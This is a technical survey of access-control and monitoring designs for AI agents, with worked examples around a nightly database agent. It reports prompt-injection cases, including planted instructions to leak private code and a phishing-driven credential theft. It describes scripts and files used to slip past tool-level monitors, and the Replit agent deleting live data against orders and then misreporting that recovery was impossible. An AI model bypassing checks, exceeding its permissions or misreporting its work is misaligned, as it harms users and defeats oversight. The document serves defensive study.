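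### Elastic least privilege

An agent can hardly prefer the plan that needs less authority if it doesn't know how much each plan needs. Parkinson and colleagues propose attaching a penalty to authority and showing that penalty to the agent, an approach they call *elastic least privilege*.

The agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions. It can temporarily borrow more within an *envelope* set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and if the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions. A *ceiling* forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much budget is left. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change an outside system.

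The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination of three properties. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The weight is multiplied by 1.5 if the session already has one of the properties, and by 3 if it has two. Repeated requests add a surcharge.

Parkinson and colleagues apply these prices to an agent that must fix a failing build in a public code repository. The agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public repository adds a way to send data out, which raises the price of reading and writing together to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. A careful agent spends 9 units reading for six minutes to find the fault. It then borrows write access for six minutes at about 14 units a minute, including the surcharge,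 which adds 84 units and brings the total to 93. An agent that borrows both permissions at the start for 20 minutes spends 240 units.

In the second half of the example, an attacker plants an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget limits it further. When it tries to publish, the ceiling blocks the attempt. Publishing stays blocked after the agent's access to the private code expires, because the session keeps a record that the agent had it.

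Parkinson and colleagues produced these figures in a short simulation, with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible. They have not tested whether real agents would respond to prices. Models that switch to a stronger tool after one brief network fault may well ignore a price. The ceiling and the budget would still apply, provided that everything the agent can do goes through the component that issues the permissions. Even then, the budget limits how long the agent holds authority, so it may not prevent a disclosure that takes seconds.

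### Who should write the policy?

Hand-written rules have worked best where researchers have compared them with alternatives. On ASB, rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand cut the attack success rate to zero. Most of the attacks that got past the rules the model wrote used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. A person who knew which tools to trust could exclude them. But a hand-written rule covers only the cases its writer foresaw, as the rule against destructive git commands at PocketOS shows.

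Writing rules by hand is also slow, so it is hardly practical for an assistant that receives a different request every few minutes. It suits the nightly agent much better, because a policy written in one afternoon applies to every run.

Rules written by a model can keep up with new requests, but they contain some errors. Progent's model-written rules let a few attacks through, and the models in the MiniScope comparison often chose permissions that were too broad. The rules also depend on what the model reads while writing them. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, which derives policies only from context that someone has designated as trusted.

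The two approaches combine well. Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules that apply to every task, and a model's rules cannot allow anything the fixed rules forbid. The nightly agent's owner could set the permitted table, service and email address by hand, and let a model propose only narrower limits for each night.

Preference-learned policies are based on the user's own choices. Zhou and Zhang describe methods that predict which data a person would share in a given context. Janus applies the user's standing rules first, then has an assistant handle the remaining calls, consulting the user if needed. These methods can fill in details that a request leaves out. But predicted consent is weaker than actual consent, particularly when the action is a payment or a deletion.

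The user choices that a system learns from may also be careless. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. A system that learned to approve every prompt would match those users' choices 93 percent of the time but give them no protection.

### What if nobody can know the needs in advance?

One objection is that an agent finds out what a task needs by doing it. In the example of Alice's email, nobody could have known from the request that the agent would have to post to Slack. A policy fixed at the start would have stopped the agent from finishing, while one broad enough for anything Alice might ask would have allowed the theft of the inbox.

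Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorisation. The user first allows limited exploration, which often needs less access than the work. The agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. If it finds none, it asks separately for the extra permission. The nightly agent's policy already works this way. The search can read postcodes but change nothing, and its result becomes the list of rows that the agent may update. If the search returns 4,000 malformed postcodes one night, somebody should check the table before anything writes to it.

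Progent's results suggest that the objection applies to fewer tasks than one might expect. When Shi and colleagues kept the initial policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agents remained about as useful. Many requests stated their goals clearly enough for the model to work out the permissions. The agents could also use harmless read-only tools throughout, so they always had permission to explore.

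Exploration is also risky, because whatever the agent reads can influence it or leak. The elastic proposal accounts for this by carrying a session's history forward, but that also blocks legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read untrusted comments and private code cannot then publish a cleaned-up version of the code without an exception from its owner or a trusted way to hand the work to a separate session.

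### The cost of refusing too much

A policy that refuses everything would stop every attack, so results on attack success mean little without a count of the legitimate actions the policy blocks. Iyer and Babu found that their gate failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool when λ was 0.5, and none of them when λ was 2. The lower setting looked more permissive but blocked more work, because the gate selected the dangerous shortcut and then blocked it.

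Ordinary policies can fail in the same way. If the nightly policy allowed the report only after a successful deployment, the operations manager would get no report on nights when the deployment failed.

Agents can still finish legitimate tasks with narrower permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 *skills*, packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs, and confirmed that 6,590 of them took actions beyond what the user's task needed. Its restrictions cut such actions by 88.56 percent, and legitimate tasks still finished.

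Limiting permissions also burdens the people who answer requests for permission. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, the attack success rate fell to zero. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on the user's habits. For a simulated user with some awareness of security, MiniScope needed a quarter as many confirmations as when the system asked about each operation separately. The Progent and MiniScope percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of policy updates and the other a share of requests. The Gmail users were also simulated, and neither result shows how carefully a tired person would read a prompt after answering dozens of others.

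Nobody is awake to answer such prompts when the nightly agent runs. Its owner would do better to run the job by day for a week or so, see which calls the policy refuses, and decide whether to allow each one before leaving the agent to run alone.

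## How does a permission keep its meaning until the action runs?

The nightly policy allows only one person to receive the report, but the mail service gets only the request and its credential. If the credential does not include the recipient limit and no other component enforces it, the agent can email the report to anyone.

### From the user's words to the service's check

Zhou and Zhang trace this kind of loss through an assistant whose user lets it send one summary, *S*, to Alice.

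| Stage | What the stage contains | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "Send summary *S* to Alice" | *S*, to Alice |
| The policy | Operation: send; content: *S*; recipient: Alice | *S*, to Alice |
| The credential | Permission to send mail | Any message, to anyone |
| The mail service's check | Is this credential valid for sending mail? | Any message, to anyone |

The credential no longer contains the limits on content and recipient, so the agent could send *S* to Bob and pass the mail service's check. This can happen even though the policy is correct and the service correctly accepts a valid credential. Stricter validation of the credential would not prevent it.

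In the travel agency example of Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, the parties wrote the wrong spending limit into their agreement. Here the policy has the right limits, but the system drops them afterwards. So someone has to check that the policy matches what the user permits, and separately that the running system enforces it. The mail service could check the content and recipient itself, or another component could check them before the request reaches it.

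### A condition for preserving the limits

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *P* is the approved policy.
- *M*(*P*) is what the system uses to implement the policy, meaning its credentials and enforcement rules.
- *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects that those controls allow.
- α translates each effect into the policy's terms. A mail server handles a transmission to an address, whereas the policy refers to a report and a person.
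- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows, in the same terms.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right, so the controls may allow only what the policy allows. They may allow less, which prevents some useful work but gives the agent no extra authority.

For the nightly agent's email, *P* allows one message a night to the operations manager, containing that night's report. Because *P* limits the number of messages per night, each member of ⟦*P*⟧ is a whole night, with either no email or exactly that email.

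Suppose the company implements this by giving the agent a token that lets it send mail. *E*(*M*(*P*)) then includes every message the account can send, such as a copy of the report to a former employee. α maps that message to "report sent to former employee", which is outside ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never sends such a message, because the condition applies to everything the controls allow.

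Now suppose a gateway holds the token, and the agent can only ask it to send the report. The gateway fills a fixed template with the night's totals, adds the manager's address and refuses a second request that night. Every night these controls allow is also in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition holds.

This conclusion depends on α being right. If the manager's address is a mailing list with twelve members, sending the report once discloses it to twelve people, only one of whom the policy permits. A version of α that only copied the address from the request would omit the other eleven. Zhou and Zhang therefore require α to include every resource or recipient that a request might reach, even if it also includes some that the request would not reach. A program can then check the condition, provided that the policy and the tool descriptions are in a suitably simple formal language and the agent cannot bypass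 the controls.

### Effect contracts

To translate a tool call into its effects, the system needs to know what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each operation an *effect contract*, which lists the resources it may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and what it may change in outside systems. The contract for the nightly agent's row update might read:

```
update_row
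  reads      one row number and postcode
  changes    the postcode in that row
  sends      nothing
```

Suppose the database also contains a rule that emails customers whenever their address changes, and the contract omits this rule. A checker that relies on the contract will approve 50 corrections because the listed effects satisfy the condition. The corrections will then send 50 customers an email in the middle of the night, which violates the condition. If a contract instead lists an effect the tool cannot produce, the checker may block work that the policy permits. Somebody also has to update the contract whenever the tool's behaviour changes.

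Writing contracts takes knowledge of each tool. AC4A, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, relies on each application to supply functions that work out which permissions a call needs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model produce a coarser description automatically. The model read each tool's name, description and inputs, and labelled its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. Yan tested it on 100 tools that had not been used to refine the model's instructions. The model's action labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69 percent of the tools, and the main action matched for 90 percent.

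Yan chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on ordinary ones. But neither the model nor the reviewers ran the tools or read their code. If a description had left out something like the customer emails, both would probably have missed it.

### Credentials that carry finer limits

OAuth scopes usually name a broad kind of operation, such as sending mail. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets an application request permission with structured fields, such as an action, a recipient and an amount. These can express limits that a scope name omits, but the service still has to define and check the fields.

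A further problem arises when an agent passes its credential to a sub-agent that needs less access. CAPMAS, which Zhou and Zhang describe, uses *Macaroons*, tokens that anyone holding them can narrow but not widen. A Macaroon does this with a keyed hash function *H*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, then adds restrictions one at a time:

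*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "send mail only")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "recipient = operations manager")

The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and the last value, *s*₂, but not the earlier values. The agent can add "before 3 a.m." by computing *s*₃ from *s*₂ and give the new token to a sub-agent. The sub-agent would need *s*₁ to remove the limit on recipients, but it cannot recover *s*₁ from the later values. A checker that has *k* recomputes the whole chain and rejects the token if the final value does not match.

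This prevents a delegate from gaining authority, but it does not make the original restrictions correct. In some of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, a model chooses the scope by comparing it with the task. If that scope is too broad, every later token can be too broad as well. The checker must also enforce each restriction. A token alone cannot track a total that several delegates share.

A valid and narrow token may still permit an action that the user did not request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, add a check for this. The agent submits a structured claim about what its call will do, and a gateway compares the claim with the call itself and with the gateway's own record of what the user asked for. For a numerical limit, the gateway requires

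amount in the call ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount authorised

Suppose the nightly agent says it will change 10 rows, but its call would change 30. The gateway refuses the call even though the policy permits 50, because the mismatch suggests something has gone wrong. An explanation, however persuasive, can't expand what the agent is allowed to do. In the researchers' 136 test scenarios, the gateway allowed none of the 96 with a clear contradiction. They wrote these scenarios themselves to test whether the gateway followed its specification, so the result doesn't show how well it would withstand a real attacker.

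### Approving one exact action

Some actions are serious enough that a person should approve each one, and it matters exactly what they approve. If they approve only "Deploy the new version", the agent still decides which file to deploy, where, and on top of what.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe an agent on Replit, a software-building platform, whose user had repeatedly told it to make no more changes. In July 2025, the agent nevertheless deleted records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from the live database, and nobody had seen the exact change before it ran.

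The slides recommend having the agent prepare a complete action for a person to approve:

1. The agent writes down the targets, values, recipients and timing without carrying anything out. It also records the conditions it assumes, such as "this quiz is not yet published".
2. A program computes a *digest* of this description, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. A person reviews the description and approves that digest. The approval records who gave it and when it expires, and contains a *nonce*, a random value that the program will accept only once.
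4. Immediately before acting, the program recomputes the digest and checks the assumed conditions again.
5. If everything matches, the program uses up the nonce and carries out the action.
6. The program saves a receipt and compares it with the outside system.

If anything has changed, the program stops and the agent prepares a new action for approval. The receipt matters because an agent's own report can be wrong. The Replit agent, for example, told its user that the data could not be restored, but the restoration worked.

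This procedure suits the nightly deployment. In the afternoon, a manager can approve a digest that covers the new program file, the service and the version currently running. At 2 a.m., the deployment goes ahead only if all three still match. The approval in the slides lasts 15 minutes, but this one would have to last overnight. The second check matters more here because there is more time for something to change.

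The row corrections are harder, because the agent finds the malformed postcodes only when it runs. The company could run the search in the evening and have someone approve the resulting list, or rely on the standing rules in the policy. An approved list should include each row's old postcode as well as the new one. If a customer corrects their own address in the meantime, the old postcode will no longer match, and the agent will not overwrite the correction.

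Zhu and Wang also require their gateway to reload the current facts before an approved draft runs. They tested only the creation of drafts, so they have not shown that this second check works.

### Closing the gap between checking and acting

Even a check made immediately before an action leaves a short gap between the two. Suppose the deployment program crashes and restarts, and two copies briefly run at once. Both find the approval unused, and both deploy. Or suppose the program confirms that a row holds the old postcode, but the customer changes it just before the agent's update arrives.

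*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for closing this gap. Its profile, EBL-Core, turns an approval into an *execution grant*, which permits one exact action to run once.

In one example, a company's treasury allows an agent to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to one approved recipient. The agent proposes a complete transfer of 7,500 USDC with a maximum fee of 25. A program compares it with a root policy that permits up to 10,000 and an operational policy that permits up to 9,000. The operational policy can add restrictions to the root policy but cannot relax it. The program also checks for evidence that the recipient is on the approved list, the account has enough money and the required people have approved. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence leads to a refusal.

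If the transfer passes, the program records its decision with digests of the action, the policies and the evidence. A separate step then issues the grant. Changing the recipient from Alice to Bob would change the action's digest, so the grant would no longer apply. A new version of either policy, even a stricter one, also makes the grant unusable, and the program has to consider the transfer again.

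A grant begins as *issued* and can become *consumed*, *expired* or *revoked*, after which nobody can use it. The central requirement is that the final check, the change from issued to consumed, and the transfer itself happen as a single step that no other event can interrupt. A database can do this for one of the nightly corrections with a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail:

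```
begin
  mark grant 81 consumed             only if it is still issued
  set row 4021 to "SW1A 1AA"         only if it still holds "SW1A1AA"
commit if both changes succeeded; otherwise undo both
```

If two copies of the agent try this at the same time, only one can consume the grant. If a customer has already edited the row, neither change takes effect.

Wu and colleagues tested their requirements on a small program of their own. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, an attempt to use a grant ran at the same time as an attempt to revoke it, and no transfer took place after a revocation. These results show that a program can meet the requirements, but this one kept its grants in memory and made a test change instead of a real payment, so a single lock could cover both the grant and the change.

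A company usually cannot update its own records and an outside mail service in one step. EBL-Core requires a refusal when this is impossible. A strict reading would rule out the nightly email unless the mail service itself checked and consumed the grant. Wu and colleagues also leave several matters to whoever deploys the system, including whether the evidence is true, whether the recorded request reflects what the user wanted, and whether the agent has another way to make the transfer.

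### The Action Evidence Boundary draft

Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, accepts that a local record and a remote service may not change together. The proposal deals with this by fixing the order of events. The *boundary* in its title is the last component that can stop an action before it reaches the system that will carry it out. This component must:

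1. build its own description of the action from facts it controls, instead of trusting the agent's description
2. verify every credential, permit and approval under that document's own rules
3. confirm that they all concern this exact action
4. confirm that they supply every kind of evidence the company requires
5. decide whether current policy permits the action
6. use up or reserve the authority, and save a record that the action is about to begin
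7. send the action, and record whether it took effect, failed or had an unknown outcome

The third step guards against a valid approval being attached to the wrong request, as when the nightly agent presents yesterday's deployment approval with today's file. The fourth step prevents one kind of evidence from replacing another, so an automatic policy decision cannot count as a named person's approval.

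The component uses up the approval before it sends anything, so a crash cannot leave that approval available for a second attempt. However, if the component crashes after using up the approval but before sending, nothing is sent and the approval is gone. The operations manager might then receive no report until somebody works out what happened, although this is usually better than a second payment or deployment.

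The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Schrock, who works for the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted the first version in July 2026. The draft's intended status is "Informational", so even publication would not make it a standard. It expires on 22 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. The proposal depends on two other unfinished drafts by Schrock, one for identifying actions and one for combining evidence. It contains no test results, so for now its value lies in the order of its steps.

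### Do people read what they approve?

A digest can prove that the program ran the action a person approved, but not that the person read it. Security researchers found this problem well before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few people pay attention to permission screens when they install an app, and that people accept familiar-looking consent forms without much thought.

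Coding agents ask for permission far more often than phone apps do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also had an interest in showing manual review's weaknesses, because it was explaining why it had made automatic review the default.

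A better test gives people commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a third-party blog, reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 percent), while an automatic classifier caught 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. These figures are second-hand and need confirmation.

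Besides tiring people, many prompts give them too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt had not told them enough. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

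Fewer prompts and reusable rules seem a natural answer to this problem. Yan tested that idea with 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and another had a model review the actions. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

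Reusable rules gave the weakest protection. The share of excessive actions blocked in the group using them was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the automatic reviewer. Members of the reusable-rules group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing rules.

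Most of them put off deciding until the action arose. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system asked for their approval each time. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Reusable rules can still be useful, because a "never" rule would have blocked those actions however tired the user was. The better result for separate approvals is also compatible with the evidence on fatigue, since people in Yan's study answered at most 18 prompts, while the lowest figure in Hyrax's account comes after at least 50.

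Other products offer an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft about one coding product, describes approvals that carry over to later sessions or sub-agents. It also describes approved commands with side effects that the command text does not mention.

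For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may only be approving out of fatigue. They also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied one deletion command may look for another that does the same thing.

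An approval can still cover several actions if its limits are clear. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping operations that carry out a single decision, and reusing an approval only while its conditions remain valid. For the nightly agent, this would mean putting all 50 corrections in one list with one digest. The manager could then review the old and new postcodes together and make one decision for the whole list.

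## Where must checks sit so that every effect passes through one?

A manager's approval of tonight's deployment limits the agent only if some component checks each deployment against that approval. An agent may have several ways to start a deployment, and a check on one doesn't cover the others. The company therefore has to choose where to put its checks between the model and the outside system.

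### One deployment, six places to check it

Suppose the nightly agent calls `deploy_service` to put version 8.2 of the billing program onto the company's servers, which a hosting platform runs. The call can meet six checks:

1. A second model reads the proposed call and the agent's task, and judges whether they fit together. The task includes this deployment, so the model approves.
2. The *dispatcher*, the part of the agent's software that turns a tool call into a running operation, compares the call with the policy. The service and version match, and this is the first deployment of the night.
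3. A *gateway*, a separate program between the agent and the services it uses, checks the arguments again and adds the platform's token to the request.
4. The operating system sees the agent's program connect to the gateway, which its rules allow.
5. A *proxy* at the network exit, which relays all outgoing traffic, sees the gateway contact the hosting platform. The platform's address is on the proxy's list.
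6. The hosting platform confirms that the token permits deployments of the billing program, and carries out the request.

Under the policy so far, the agent has no shell. Suppose the company adds one so that the agent can test each release. The agent writes a script, `check_release.sh`, which runs the tests and then sends the hosting platform the same deployment request. The agent starts the script with an ordinary call to the shell tool.

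The judging model now receives a request to run a script with a harmless name. It may find the deployment if it reads the script, but the script could also download its last step while running. The dispatcher records a permitted shell call rather than a deployment, so the limit of one deployment a night wouldn't stop the agent from deploying again through the usual tool. The script bypasses the gateway by contacting the platform directly.

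The other three checks still run. The operating system can block the script from starting, reading files or opening a connection, although nothing at that level identifies the connection as a deployment. The proxy can block traffic from the agent's machine to the platform. The platform checks the token, but the deployment goes ahead if the script has found a valid one on the disk, as the agent at PocketOS did.

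Two rules close this route: the agent's machine may connect only to the gateway, and only the gateway holds the token. The script then has to send its request through the gateway, which identifies it as a deployment and applies the nightly limit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts this kind of arrangement as a reference monitor, provided the gateways and proxies together check every relevant action before it runs and nothing can bypass them.

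Many agent products don't make every effect pass through a check. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares their checks to a software library, which a program can choose not to call, and contrasts this with an operating system's core, which every program has to go through.

### What each place sees, misses and costs

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | What it can stop | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
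| Judging model | The proposed action, the task and the conversation | What a program does after it starts | Actions that break no written rule but don't suit the task | Another model call for each action, and some wrong answers |
| Dispatcher | The tool's name and arguments | Scripts, and side effects inside tools | A forbidden tool, argument or repeat | Rules for every tool |
| Gateway | Requests from every agent connected to it | Anything that takes another route | The same as the dispatcher, for many agents; it can also withhold credentials | A server to run, with rules to keep current |
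| Operating system | Files, processes and connections, whatever started them | What an operation means, and work on other machines | Access outside the permitted files, programs and addresses | Some slowdown, and error messages that explain little |
| Network exit | Destinations, and contents if it decrypts the traffic | Local changes, and misuse of a permitted destination | Connections to unlisted addresses | A list to maintain; decryption exposes private traffic to the proxy |
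| Service | The final request and its credential | The agent's task, and what happens in other services | Whatever its permissions can express | Separate set-up for each service |

A model-based monitor can detect that an action makes no sense for the task, which fixed rules often can't. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor refuses forbidden access 99 percent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 percent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which reports experiments on three command-line agents already in use, adds that a model-based monitor judges text that the agent controls.

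A harmful action may match what the user asked for. InfoQ (2026) describes a test in which a phishing attack led an employee to tell Claude Code to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic, Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A judge that compared the action with the user's instruction would have found no conflict. A rule against reading the credentials or connecting to the outside address would have stopped the theft, regardless of who requested it.

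Gateways apply a rule reliably once they have it, but a company with several gateways has to get every change to all of them. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested what happens when an update goes missing. In one set-up, two policy engines received a new denial and refused all 225 calls. In another, the update never reached the file service, so a forbidden file change went through while the database refused its call. When agents driven by a language model ran 20 times with an update missing like this, they made 145 changes across 16 of the runs.

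### How much gets past the tool layer

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters which route an agent takes to break a rule. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before committing (saving a set of changes to the project's history). For each rule, a coding agent produced five sequences of actions. Two obeyed the rule and three broke it, one with a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through a harmless-looking file containing the forbidden step.

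The researchers tested several kinds of enforcement on these 190 sequences. A judging model, pattern matching on tool calls, and a system that tracks data between tool calls each detected 34 to 40 percent of the 114 violations, but almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane, the researchers' own system, enforces rules inside the operating system and detected 77.2 percent. After a model revised the rules behind ActPlane's failures, detection rose to 94.7 percent, although the revision used evidence from the same cases.

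ActPlane follows an action through a script by labelling processes and files. A process that reads a file of passwords, for example, gets a label, which spreads to any process it starts and any file it writes. If a labelled process then tries to connect to an outside address, a rule can block the connection, no matter which tool call began the chain.

By design, two thirds of the violations were indirect, so the totals don't describe everyday work. All the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. The results therefore favour checks in the operating system mainly for agents that can write and run programs.

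### How an operating-system sandbox works

A program can open a file, start another program or use the network only through a *system call*, a request to the *kernel*, which is the core of the operating system. A sandbox restricts what a program can do through these calls. Any process the program starts inherits the restrictions, so a script gets no more access than the shell that ran it.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a typical set of file rules. By default, the sandboxed shell can write only inside the current working folder, but it can read the whole computer except for certain denied folders. An access token stored elsewhere on the disk therefore stays readable unless someone blocks it. The limits also apply to programs started from the shell, including `terraform`, which sets up cloud servers.

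Anthropic gives the sandboxed program no network access except a local connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy restricts which domains the program can reach and prompts the user about new ones. For the nightly agent, the proxy should block new domains, since nobody is there to answer.

A list of permitted domains doesn't control what happens at those domains. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, for example, agents reached the wider internet through a package service they were allowed to use. A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply rules to individual requests as well as destinations.

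NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends secret injection, which supplies credentials without sharing them with the agent. The gateway in the deployment example works this way. Because the agent never holds the token, a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it, though the agent could still be tricked into sending the gateway a harmful request.

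Programs in an ordinary sandbox share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel may let a hostile program escape. NVIDIA therefore recommends, where possible, running the agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports that its monitor for agents in a small virtual machine adds only about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

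A sandbox also has to be running. Anthropic says that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Nobody would read that warning at 2 a.m., so the nightly agent's owner should use the setting that stops the job when the sandbox can't start.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory for agents that can run code:

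- Block network connections except to known destinations. An open connection can let an attacker take data out or control the machine remotely.
- Block writes outside the agent's working folder. Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as `~/.zshrc`, which runs when a user opens a terminal. An attacker could also plant a fake copy of a common program there, which would remain after the agent had finished.
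- Block writes to configuration files, even inside the working folder. These files can define *hooks*, commands that run when certain events happen, and commands that start tool servers. Both often run outside the sandbox. In a shared code repository, a poisoned hook can affect everyone who copies the repository.

NVIDIA would let a person approve exceptions to the first two controls, one action at a time, but not for destinations and files on the organisation's fixed list. It would never let the agent edit configuration files, which only the user could change, by hand. InfoQ describes a case that supports this strictness. A repository's settings file for Claude Code could define a hook that ran at start-up, before the user had decided whether to trust the repository. The fix delayed reading such files until after that decision.

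NVIDIA also advises restricting name lookups to trusted servers, to prevent leaks like the one through `ping`. Those servers would also have to refuse lookups for unfamiliar domains, or the leak would continue.

The list is based on the team's experience with planted instructions, mostly on developers' machines, rather than on a measured comparison of controls. It also doesn't address the nightly agent's main risk. An agent that obeyed all three rules could still empty a database table through a connection it had permission to use.

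### When a tool does more than the monitor checked

A monitor approves a description of an action, so the action must do nothing beyond that description. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write this condition as

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

Here *a* is the action, and Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the monitor has checked. *S* is the state of the agent and its surroundings, including its tools and their settings. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects that occur when the action runs in that state. Req(*a*) does not depend on *S*, so a change to a tool can add effects without changing Req(*a*).

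The condition supplies the first link in a chain:

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

*P* is the authority the agent has at that moment, and *B* is the most the user has agreed to. The monitor checks that the request lies within *P*, and the system keeps *P* within *B*. If the first link also holds, the action can't exceed what the user agreed to. The proof also requires that every protected effect goes through the monitor and that the agent can't alter the monitor.

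Zhang and Zhang show how a changed tool breaks the chain. A user lets a coding agent edit source files and run tests locally, and at first the agent has no tool that can use the network. Its software then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor, and the test runner starts sending its output there. The sets are now:

Req(*a*) = {run local tests}

Eff(*S*, *a*) = {run local tests, send output to an outside server}

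The monitor approves the action because the user has permitted local tests. This follows its rule correctly, but the output leaves the machine. If the agent runs the tests nightly, the leak recurs each time.

Comparing the list of tools with an approved copy would reveal the new service in this example, but would miss a tool whose behavior changed while its name and description stayed the same. Zhang and Zhang suggest several ways to establish the condition, including checks on system calls and proxies around tools. For instance, if the test runner's sandbox allowed no outside connections, the upload would fail and the action's effects would stay within the request. If a tool runs on a supplier's server, the company's sandbox can control only what the agent sends to the tool.

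The proof covers effects one at a time. An agent permitted to read a secret and send a message could put the secret in the message, and both effects would lie within *B*. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often real tools change in ways that break the condition.

### Typed mediation in Metis

Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes a program that runs an agent and checks its tool calls before they take effect. Models from different companies produce tool calls in different formats. Metis converts them all into *typed events*, records with fixed fields such as an identifier, a tool name and the tool's input. Built-in tools, plugins and outside tool servers all go through the same permission gate, which works through these checks in order until one settles the matter:

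1. If the session is in plan mode, refuse any change, even if an old rule allows it.
2. Apply the checks on protected paths and secret files, which the user can't switch off by choosing a more permissive mode.
3. Apply any rule that matches the call.
4. Check whether the call goes outside the permitted folders.
5. Otherwise, follow the default for the session's mode.

The check returns allow, ask or deny. When a model proposes several calls together, Metis waits for the user to answer every question before any of the calls takes effect. If the nightly agent proposed the deployment and the email together, the email couldn't go out until the manager had decided about the deployment.

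Metis also sorts the permitted calls by how they may interfere with each other. Some can run at the same time, some must wait in a queue, and some must run alone. Yu ran the same five operations 30 times with this sorting and 30 times one after another. The median time was 14.1 milliseconds with sorting and 26.0 milliseconds without, so a program can check calls and still run some of them in parallel. Both versions went through Metis, so the comparison doesn't measure how much time the checks add.

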